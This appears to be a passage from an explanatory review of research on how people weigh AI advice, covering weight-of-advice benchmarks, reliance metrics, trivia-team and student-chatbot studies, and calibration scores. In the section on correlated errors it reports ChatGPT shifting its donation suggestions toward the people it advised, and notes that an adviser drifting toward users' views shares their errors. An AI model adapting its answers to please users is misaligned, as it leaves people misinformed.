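Comparing two weights shows which adviser people prefer, but not whether they use either one enough. That requires a benchmark. Suppose that a person's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10 and an AI's have errors with a standard deviation of 5. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of the final error is:

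(1 − w)² × 100 + w² × 25

The best weight, which makes this as small as possible, is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Here that is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. For an adviser who is only as accurate as the person, it is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5. The next table shows the standard deviation of the final error for several weights.

| Weight of advice | AI adviser (error of 5) | Adviser like oneself (error of 10) |
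|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Someone who gives both advisers a weight of 0.4 underuses both. With the equal adviser, this raises their error only slightly, from the best possible 7.1 to 7.2. With the AI, it raises their error from 4.5 to 6.3, which is worse than the 5.0 they would get by simply copying the AI. An attribution experiment would still find no bias against AI in this person, because they give both advisers the same weight.

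The formula can also be used to infer how accurate a person believes an AI to be from the weight they give its estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models people as weighting each source by how precise they believe it to be. On that assumption, a person who gives an AI a weight of 0.4 is behaving as if its errors had a standard deviation of about 12, when the true figure is 5. But people might also choose a low weight for another reason, such as wanting the answer to be their own.

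Logg and colleagues compared the weight people gave to advice with a benchmark of this kind. Some participants received advice from one randomly chosen person, for whom the best weight is 0.5. Others received it from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's guesses, for which the best weight is almost exactly 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm but also underused it more, by 0.66 compared with 0.26. The best weight was 0.5 higher for the algorithm, but the weight participants gave it was only 0.1 higher, a fifth of the adjustment they should have made.

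Participants learned only that the algorithm was "based on estimates of 314 participants," and they may not have realized how accurate that would make it. Their caution may therefore have been a reasonable response to a vague description, even though it was far too strong for advice that accurate.

### Good and bad advice under each name

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, varied both the source and the accuracy of advice. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph and then saw advice from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the experiment that varied accuracy, half of the advice was correct and half was double the correct number.

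People gave more weight to the algorithm overall, especially on difficult photographs. They gave bad advice less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it was attributed to the crowd and just over 0.14 when it was attributed to the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues interpret this as people penalizing algorithms more harshly for bad advice. It also means that people distinguished slightly better between good and bad advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The extra 0.035 is small and only just statistically significant, and a number that is double the correct one is easier to spot than most chatbot errors.

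A newer experiment shows that the ranking of sources can depend on how the weight of advice is calculated. Liu and Sinchaisri asked 69 people on a university course to forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications to a grant program. Labels attributed the advice to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Participants' average weight of advice was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. Fitting a single weight to all the forecasts for each source instead gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55.

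The city's AI therefore came last by one method and first by the other. Fitting a single weight gives more influence to forecasts where the advice was far from the first estimate. The margins of error were also wide. Everyone received advice from the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so a difference between two sources might come from the tasks. The experiment shows that people use advice from all three sources, but it does not support ranking them.

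### Live conversations

A chatbot usually gives its advice in a conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told participants they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

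People rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, but they did not give significantly different amounts. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation from its figures, the true average donation after talking to ChatGPT could be anywhere from £10 less to £1 more than with no advice.

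ChatGPT and the human advisers said different things, so ChatGPT's high rating is not an effect of its name. ChatGPT wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the humans, and was much more likely to give reasons. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had.

Trust may still affect reliance even though the donations were similar. When the advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90, so people who followed ChatGPT closely and people who half ignored a human could have ended up giving similar amounts. Most participants started with a preference of their own, so calculating the weight of advice for those who received a specific suggestion would be a better test.

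### When the person and the adviser make the same mistakes

ChatGPT also adapted to the people it was advising. When Maier and colleagues asked it the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving little more than a third of that on average. There is no correct donation, but on a factual question, an adviser that moves toward the user's view will tend to share the user's errors, as will one that has relied on the same misleading article as the user.

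Correlated errors change the benchmark. If the correlation between the errors is r, and the standard deviations are s for the person and a for the adviser, the best weight is:

(s² − r × s × a) / (s² + a² − 2 × r × s × a)

If the person's error is 10 and the AI's is 5, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the best weight on the AI's advice from 0.8 to about 0.89, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1. Shared mistakes make the advice less useful, but they also make the person's own estimate less useful for correcting the AI's. Since the AI is more accurate, the person should rely on it more. Above 0.5, the formula gives a weight greater than 1, which means the person's final estimate moves past the AI's. That would be risky for anyone who didn't know the correlation precisely.

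If an adviser is as accurate as the person, the best weight for its advice is 0.5 however correlated their errors are, but the advice helps less as the correlation rises. Averaging reduces the person's error from 10 to 7.1 if the errors are independent, but only to 8.7 if their correlation is 0.5. If the adviser is less accurate than the person, correlation also lowers the best weight. For an adviser with an error of 20, the best weight is 0.2 if the errors are independent and 0 if their correlation is 0.5.

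The best weight to give the AI's estimates also depends on whether they are biased. If they are 5 too high on average and the person doesn't know it, the best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.67, assuming the person's errors and the AI's are independent. Researchers who use 0.8 as a benchmark without measuring bias and error correlation could mistake justified caution for under-reliance.

### When a label is evidence

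Researchers who run attribution experiments treat the label as irrelevant because both groups see the same content, but the participants don't know that. Outside the laboratory, a source's name can be good evidence about whether its claims are true, and it would be odd to expect participants to ignore this. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, found that information suggesting how good an adviser is was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave to advice. Participants probably read "AI" or "algorithm" as information of this kind.

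A slight difference in reliability would justify the small effects of AI labels on news. Suppose a reader believes that 90% of unlabeled headlines are true, but would give one particular headline only a 60% chance of being true if it were unlabeled. An AI label lowers this estimate to 56%, about the size of drop found by Altay and Gilardi and by Wang and colleagues. That drop is right if 88% of AI-labeled headlines are true. If only 70% were true, the label should lower the estimate to 28%, and the drop in these experiments would be much too small.

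*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* counters that a label gives a category and no evidence about the particular item. That is true, but a category is still informative if its members differ in reliability from everything else. The better objection is that "AI" is too broad a category. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 differ so much in how often they are right that a label naming the model would give readers more information.

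Readers may learn very little from a missing label. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that most newspapers don't reveal when they use AI. Suppose that AI writes 40 of every 100 articles but only 4 of them carry a label, and that 80% of AI articles and 90% of human ones are accurate. The 96 unlabeled articles include 36 by AI, so about 86% of them are accurate. The difference in accuracy between labeled and unlabeled articles is then about 6 points, smaller than the 10-point difference between AI and human articles. Readers who assume that every unlabeled article is by a human will trust those articles a little too much.

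Researchers can test whether people are treating a label as evidence by asking how many of 100 items from each source they expect to be right. A reader might expect 90 from journalists and 70 from an AI, when an audit finds that both get 88 right. Rating the AI's articles lower is consistent with the reader's belief, but that belief is wrong, and showing the reader the audit should remove the difference in ratings. If the reader accepts the audit's figures and still rates the AI's articles lower, the remaining difference cannot come from doubts about accuracy.

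## Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Someone who says they distrust an AI may still follow it when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. To find out whether people do this, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without the advice, so they usually have participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Experiments on the weight of advice follow the same steps but ask for numerical estimates, while here each answer is either right or wrong.

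That makes eight possible outcomes, which Raees and Papangelis list along with the labels that researchers have given them.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Label that ignores the first answer | Label that uses the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
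| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |

The fourth column can be misleading because it compares the advice only with the final answer. In the top row, the person was wrong before seeing the advice and stayed wrong afterward. Calling this over-reliance attributes the mistake to the AI's advice, which may not have caused it.

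### Why agreement and switching are not enough

Many studies report how often people's final answers match the AI's (the agreement fraction) or how often people who initially disagree with the AI switch to its answer (the switch fraction). Neither figure shows whether the person or the AI was right.

Suppose a person and an AI each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are unrelated. On average, both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4, so the person's initial answers match the AI's on 68. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right on 16 of those. The table shows the results if Ruth switches to the AI's answer only when the AI is right, Petra switches only when it is wrong, and Colin never switches.

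| | Switches, out of 32 | Final answers that match the AI's | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 16 | 84 | 96 |
| Petra | 16 | 84 | 64 |
| Someone who switches at random half the time | 16 | 84 | 80 |
| Colin | 0 | 68 | 80 |
| Someone who always switches | 32 | 100 | 80 |

Ruth and Petra have the same agreement and switch fractions, although Ruth makes perfect use of the advice and Petra would do better without it. Accuracy distinguishes Ruth from Petra, but not Colin from someone who always switches.

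Colin's row also shows why researchers learn so little from cases where the person and the AI already agree. He never looks at the advice, yet his answers match 64 of the AI's 80 right answers and only 4 of its 20 wrong ones, purely because of what he knows about the questions. A researcher who never asked for his first answers would conclude that he accepts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which would give him a d' of 1.68, higher than Anna's.

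Agreement can affect people in ways the two-step protocol doesn't record. According to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. Someone could start and finish with the right answer but adopt a bad argument for it from the AI.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that leave out the cases where both sides were right or both were wrong:

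relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Ruth scores 1 on both measures and Petra scores 0 on both. Colin has a relative AI reliance of 0 and a relative self-reliance of 1, and someone who always switches has the reverse scores. Using only one of the measures would therefore give a perfect score to either Colin or the person who always switches.

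Someone who switches at random 30% of the time will, on average, have a relative AI reliance of 0.3 and a relative self-reliance of 0.7. Random switching at any rate gives scores that add up to 1 on average, so a total well above 1 is evidence that a person can tell right advice from wrong. If all the tasks in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets had been yes-or-no questions, people's relative AI reliance would be 0.34 and their relative self-reliance 0.80, for a total of 1.14, which is not much better than chance.

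An experiment on explanations shows why researchers need to report both measures. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only identified the features behind the AI's advice. However, relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. Taken separately, these results would support opposite recommendations about using examples. The ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ, but together the results suggest that examples made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

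The two measures also leave out most of the data. In the example, 100 questions produce only 16 cases for each measure, and a more accurate AI would leave even fewer cases in which the person could resist a wrong answer.

### Bad luck and bad judgment

Schemmer and colleagues' measures judge each decision by its outcome. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to this. If a certain kind of answer is right 90% of the time, accepting it is good judgment, but one time in ten the person will be wrong and the researcher will record over-reliance. Guo and colleagues would rather judge the person's strategy than the outcome, a distinction they credit to Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld.

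They also argue that the usual definitions lead to contradictions. People with an AI's help often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests people should follow the AI more. Yet in some of these experiments, most of the losses came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should follow it less.

They solve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the AI is right in similar cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 cases, the person can see cues that the AI is right, such as a quotation that matches its source, and the AI is right in 90% of these cases. In the other 40, the cues are missing and the AI is right 40% of the time. The AI is therefore right in 70 cases (54 plus 16) and the person in 30.

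The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 60 cases with cues, getting 54 right, and rejects its advice in the other 40, getting 24 right, for a total of 78. Always following the AI gets 70. Suppose Sam ignores the cues and follows the AI at random half the time. Sam gets 50 right.

Compared with the ideal decision-maker, Sam makes two mistakes: following the AI too rarely and choosing worse cases in which to follow it. To separate these two mistakes, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as Sam does. That person would follow it in 50 of the 60 cases with cues and get 45 right. They would keep their own answer in the other 10, getting 1 right, and in the 40 cases without cues, getting 24 right, for a total of 70.

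| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | How often the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own | 50% |
| Rational baseline | The better of always following the AI and never following it | 70 right |
| Rational benchmark | The best score possible with the information the person can see | 78 right |
| Reliance loss | What the person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely | 78 − 70 = 8 |
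| Discrimination loss | What the person loses by following it in the wrong cases | 70 − 50 = 20 |

Sam therefore loses 8 decisions to under-reliance and 20 to poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is also 8 here, so they would report a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 2.5. The gap is the most that a person's own judgment could add to following whichever of the two is better.

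Sam follows 35 of the 70 right pieces of advice and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures equal 0.5. These scores show that Sam doubts right and wrong advice equally, but they don't show how much Sam would gain from following the AI more often and how much from reading the cues.

The next table compares Sam with other people facing the same 100 disagreements.

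| How the person decides | Times they follow the AI | Right answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI whenever there are cues | 60 | 78 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it in only 40 of the 60 cases with cues | 40 | 62 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 16 | 0 |
| Follows it at random 80 times | 80 | 62 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 12 |
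| Sam | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8 | 20 |
| Always follows it | 100 | 70 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Colin | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 48 | 0 |

The top row supports the objection to judging by outcomes. Nobody with the same information could expect to do better than the ideal decision-maker, who still accepts 6 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones, and so scores well below 1 on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures.

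The person in the second row is skeptical but discerning, much like Ben. They follow the AI less often than Sam does but get 12 more questions right, and they only need to learn that the AI deserves more trust. Telling Sam the same thing would help much less. If Sam followed the AI at random 60 times, which is the ideal rate, the reliance loss would disappear, but Sam would still get only 54 questions right.

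Someone who always or never follows the AI has no opportunity to choose the wrong cases, so the zeros in the bottom two rows don't show that these people are discerning. Colin's discrimination loss is 0 whether or not he can read the cues, and his d' was uninformative for the same reason.

Measuring losses in right answers also keeps a harmless difference in reliance from looking serious. If the person and the AI were equally likely to be right in every case, the person's score would be the same however often they followed the AI, so the reliance loss would be 0.

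### Following more without judging better

Two people in the table get 62 questions right. If both had started out like Sam, one would have improved by following the AI more often, and the other by following it less often but choosing better when to follow it. Schoeffer makes this point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* about experiments that try to improve how people use AI. Two changes to a system can raise accuracy by the same amount even if one makes people follow the AI more and the other less. Following the AI more often can also raise accuracy without people getting any better at telling right advice from wrong, as happens here because the AI is right in 70 of the 100 disagreements.

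This may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI that draws on several types of input. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken into parts. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people recognize wrong advice.

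### Three experiments reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Lai and Tan found that people made better decisions and accepted more of the AI's predictions when it gave them more information. Guo and colleagues found that in every condition they analyzed, participants would have done better by always following the AI, and that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' own judgments. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

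They also found that participants had a smaller discrimination loss when told how accurate the AI was than when shown highlights of the words behind its prediction. The reliance loss was similar. This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it couldn't by itself show which predictions were wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that it helped because it gave participants information about how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, which the highlighted words did not.

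In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They did better than the AI alone or people alone, but the AI's explanations gave no further benefit. People given explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance.

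The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is correct, a general warning to trust the AI less would have had little effect on their scores, even though the original result seems to support one. Participants needed help recognizing which answers were likely to be wrong.

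In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the question, and others had to make their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

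This suggests that the two-step protocol changes the behavior it is meant to measure. People at home usually ask a chatbot before settling on an answer, so results from people who had to commit to an answer first may make everyday reliance look better than it is.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate. No two hotel reviews are the same, so researchers can't easily know how often the AI is right about reviews like a given one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues used an upper limit on the benchmark, which treats the recorded outcomes as if an ideal decision-maker could have predicted them. In the example, this would raise the benchmark from 78 to 100, and Sam's losses would be 20 and 30 instead of 8 and 20. Some of the bad luck that the framework was supposed to remove would count as bad judgment again. They also calculated a lower limit by grouping similar cases, and report that their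 conclusions held.

Discrimination loss may arise because people misjudge when the AI is likely to be right or when they themselves are. Even a good estimate of the loss doesn't show its source.

### A field without an agreed measure

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments from 2018 onward that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found 22 that met their criteria. The studies had no agreed metric. Ten used labels that ignore the person's first answer, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or harmful. When a person with a wrong first answer switches to right advice, the switch counts as "appropriate reliance" under the first approach, "correct AI reliance" under the second, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

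Studies can also use the same term for different calculations. The review defines the over-reliance rate as the number of times people abandoned a right answer because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. Sam abandoned a right answer 15 times in 100 disagreements, a rate of 15%. Schemmer and colleagues divide by only the cases in which the AI was wrong, of which Sam had 30, so their method gives 50%. A reader who compared two papers without checking the denominators could mistake this gap for a large difference in behavior.

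Thirteen of the studies measured over-reliance separately, compared with eight for under-reliance. This makes it harder to tell from the literature how much people lose by doubting good advice.

Twenty of the studies used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Nearly half of them set tasks outside the participants' expertise. People who know little about a subject have few cues for judging advice about it, so these studies may underestimate how well people judge advice on subjects they know well.

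### Experts with two AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people with more expertise. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. For one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The study recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

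The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Someone who always picked the right AI answer when there was one would have scored only 77.6%, so the people contributed something that the AI systems did not. When neither the team nor the AI systems had the right answer at first, the team still reached it in 5.5% of cases. This is much less likely to happen on a yes-or-no question.

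Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their chances for help and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. They interpret this as a tendency toward under-reliance. Both rates look very low next to those in Berger and colleagues' datasets, where people rejected right advice about two-thirds of the time. However, much of the difference comes from how often the teams had an answer of their own to keep.

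Teams were unsure of their first answer in 820 of the 998 chances for help, and they missed only 1.1% of those chances. When they were confident in a wrong answer, they missed 16.9%. The miss rate was highest, at 64.5%, in the 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one. Misses in those cases made up about half of all missed chances.

The 1.7% has a similar explanation. In 604 of the 666 cases behind it, at least one AI agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to change its mind. In the other 62, no AI agreed, and the team was misled 12.9% of the time. That is only about eight decisions, but 12.9% is still a better guide than 1.7% to how often people are misled when they are right and no AI supports them.

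Both headline rates are also approximate. The 998 and 666 cases add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study, even though a first answer can't be both wrong and right. The formula for missed chances counts only teams that kept their first answer, so it leaves out teams that missed the available help by switching to one AI's wrong answer when the other AI was right.

Players in the study also tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, but these features only weakly predicted a right answer. Coherent reasoning and signs of understanding the question were better predictors. Specific evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked highly both for attracting players and for predicting right answers. Relying on weak cues like these would produce a discrimination loss even in people who followed the AI exactly as often as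 they should.

Players improved with practice. When the two AI teammates disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The questions came in themed rounds, so some of the rise may reflect easier choices in later rounds.

For another type of question, teams had to decide whether to let an AI teammate answer without first seeing what it would say. They could mute it for the rest of the game. Muting well depends on judging a system's overall reliability rather than spotting its wrong answers. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on, and teams gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have earned. But 73% of the muting decisions came after the ideal moment.

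The participants were keen competitors working in teams, and the organizers designed the questions to be hard for both people and AI. The AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. A stronger model would give wrong advice less often, but its mistakes might be harder to spot.

### Conversations without a first answer

People often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore couldn't record a first answer when they analyzed 315 conversations from fall 2023 between university students and ChatGPT about quiz questions. Instead, they recorded whether ChatGPT was correct, whether its reply was relevant, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was right.

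Students followed relevant, correct advice and got the right answer in 20.6% of conversations. In another 20.9%, they followed such advice but still got the question wrong. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly said to divide the heat by the temperature. The student divided by 20 rather than 293, apparently using degrees Celsius instead of kelvins. The student was right to accept the advice but applied it incorrectly.

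Students ignored relevant, correct advice and got the question wrong in 14.6% of conversations, and they followed incorrect advice and got it wrong in 4.1%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. However, ChatGPT made factual errors in only 17.8% of conversations, so students had far fewer chances to be misled. When it did make errors, students followed the advice more than half the time (30 of 56 conversations). They still got the right answer in 17 of those 30, so the quality of advice can be only loosely connected to the quality of the result. Another AI model assigned most of the labels and agreed with human coders a little over 85% of the time, so small differences between these categories mean little.

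Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures do not work for open-ended chat. A conversation may have no single moment of decision, because the user keeps rephrasing and asking again, and an early reply can influence how they think about the problem from then on. A reply can also be partly right. A user might accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or follow the recommendation for other reasons, and it is unclear whether either counts as reliance. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no right answer to compare the user's choice with.

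Partly right answers are the easiest of these problems to deal with, at least for factual questions, because researchers can count claims. Suppose a reply makes ten claims, eight of them true, and a user writing a report keeps six of the true claims and one of the false ones. The user has accepted 75% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. A researcher who marked the whole reply as accepted or rejected would miss that difference. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring acceptance of the separate parts of a reply, comparing users' drafts before and after they see it, and planting errors to see whether users catch them. Researchers still can't tell from counting claims which ones the user would have believed anyway, so they would have to ask beforehand or compare the user with people who never saw the reply.

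For subjective questions, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted, if necessary days or weeks later. They would define over-reliance as relying on the chatbot and not getting the desired result. This approach lets researchers study advice that has no answer key, but a sensible decision can turn out badly, which is the weakness Guo and colleagues criticize in other measures. By this definition, the quiz student who divided by 20 would also have relied too much on a correct formula.

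## Whether people's confidence in an answer matches its accuracy

Whether someone follows a chatbot's advice depends on how much they believe it, what they already know, and how serious a mistake would be. Researchers can measure belief more directly by showing people an AI's answer, asking how likely it is to be right, from 0% to 100%, and comparing their replies with an answer key. This works even when people have no answer of their own.

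A single answer can't show whether a person's confidence matches their accuracy, because an answer rated at 70% can be right or wrong without contradicting the rating. Researchers therefore collect many ratings and calculate two scores. One measures whether the ratings roughly match how often the answers are right, and the other measures whether right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones.

### Expected calibration error

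To measure the size of the numbers, researchers sort the ratings into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin they take the gap between the average rating and the share of answers that were right, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × |average confidence − share right|)

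Suppose a woman is 90% confident in each of 60 answers and 50% confident in each of 40 others. In the first group 45 are right (75%), and in the second 24 are right (60%). Her expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.13. Comparing her average confidence (74%) with the answers' overall accuracy (69%) would understate the error, because her overconfidence in the first group partly cancels her underconfidence in the second.

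The score is unreliable for individuals. A perfectly calibrated person who rated 40 answers, four in each of ten bins, would show an average error of about 0.16 by chance alone. Pooling many people's ratings reduces this problem, but then one person's excessive trust can cancel out another's excessive doubt.

The second score is usually the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. It depends only on the order of the ratings, so a person who halved every rating would get the same score.

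### Calibrated but undiscerning

Suppose an AI gets 140 out of 200 answers right. Joan puts her confidence in every answer at 70%. Victor puts his at 90% for 150 of the answers, of which 135 are right, and at 10% for the other 50, of which 5 are right. Both have an expected calibration error of zero, although Joan's ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, does distinguish them. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. Joan is off by 0.3 when an answer is right and by 0.7 when it is wrong, so her score is:

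0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

In both of Victor's groups, nine answers in ten turn out as he expects, leaving an error of 0.1, and one in ten leaves an error of 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The difference of 0.12 comes from one of three parts that make up the score:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration term − resolution

The uncertainty depends only on how often the AI is right, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The calibration term is the average squared gap between a rating and the share of answers with that rating that are right, which is zero for both people. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of a person's groups departs from the overall accuracy. Joan has only one group, so her resolution is zero. Victor's is:

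0.75 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.7)² = 0.12

Lee and See's resolution, the change in trust divided by the change in reliability, is similar in concept to resolution in the Brier score but is calculated differently. The Brier score's resolution term rewards people for separating good answers from bad ones even if they are more confident in the bad ones, an error that the calibration term penalizes.

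The next table adds Ruth, Colin and Petra. Ruth and Petra divide the answers into the same two groups as Victor.

| | Rating for the better 75 answers | Rating for the worse 25 | Expected calibration error | Area under the curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Victor | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Ruth | 50% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Colin | 30% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
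| Petra | 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Ruth and Joan have the same Brier score because Ruth's doubt worsens her score by exactly as much as her discernment improves it. Reporting only the Brier score would hide the difference between them, and reporting only the calibration error would make Joan look far better than Ruth.

### What users believe and what the model's own numbers show

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's ratings with a measure of the AI's own confidence. A language model answering a multiple-choice question assigns each option a probability, which users don't normally see. The researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For short-answer trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to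 "true."

The study tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o mini on trivia. Their makers have since replaced all three. In total, 301 people in the United States each read the models' explanations for 40 answers and rated how likely each answer was to be right.

| | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
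|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5, area under the curve | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2, area under the curve | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini, area under the curve | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers calls the mismatch between what models know and what people think they know the "calibration gap." This gap was small for GPT-4o mini, with a calibration error of 0.17 compared with 0.14. But people were much worse than the model at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, and hardly better than chance. Reporting only the calibration error would have hidden most of the problem.

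People mostly believed the models too much. Some of this may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers included as many low-confidence answers as high-confidence ones where they could. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% in the larger sample they came from. A participant who expected 85% would have been right about the larger sample but looked overconfident in the study. This explanation doesn't apply to PaLM 2, which got about half of the questions right in both sets.

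In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure," whatever the model's actual confidence. People's confidence in the answers rose with each step. They were also more confident after long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, than after short ones, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra words did not help people spot errors, as the area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

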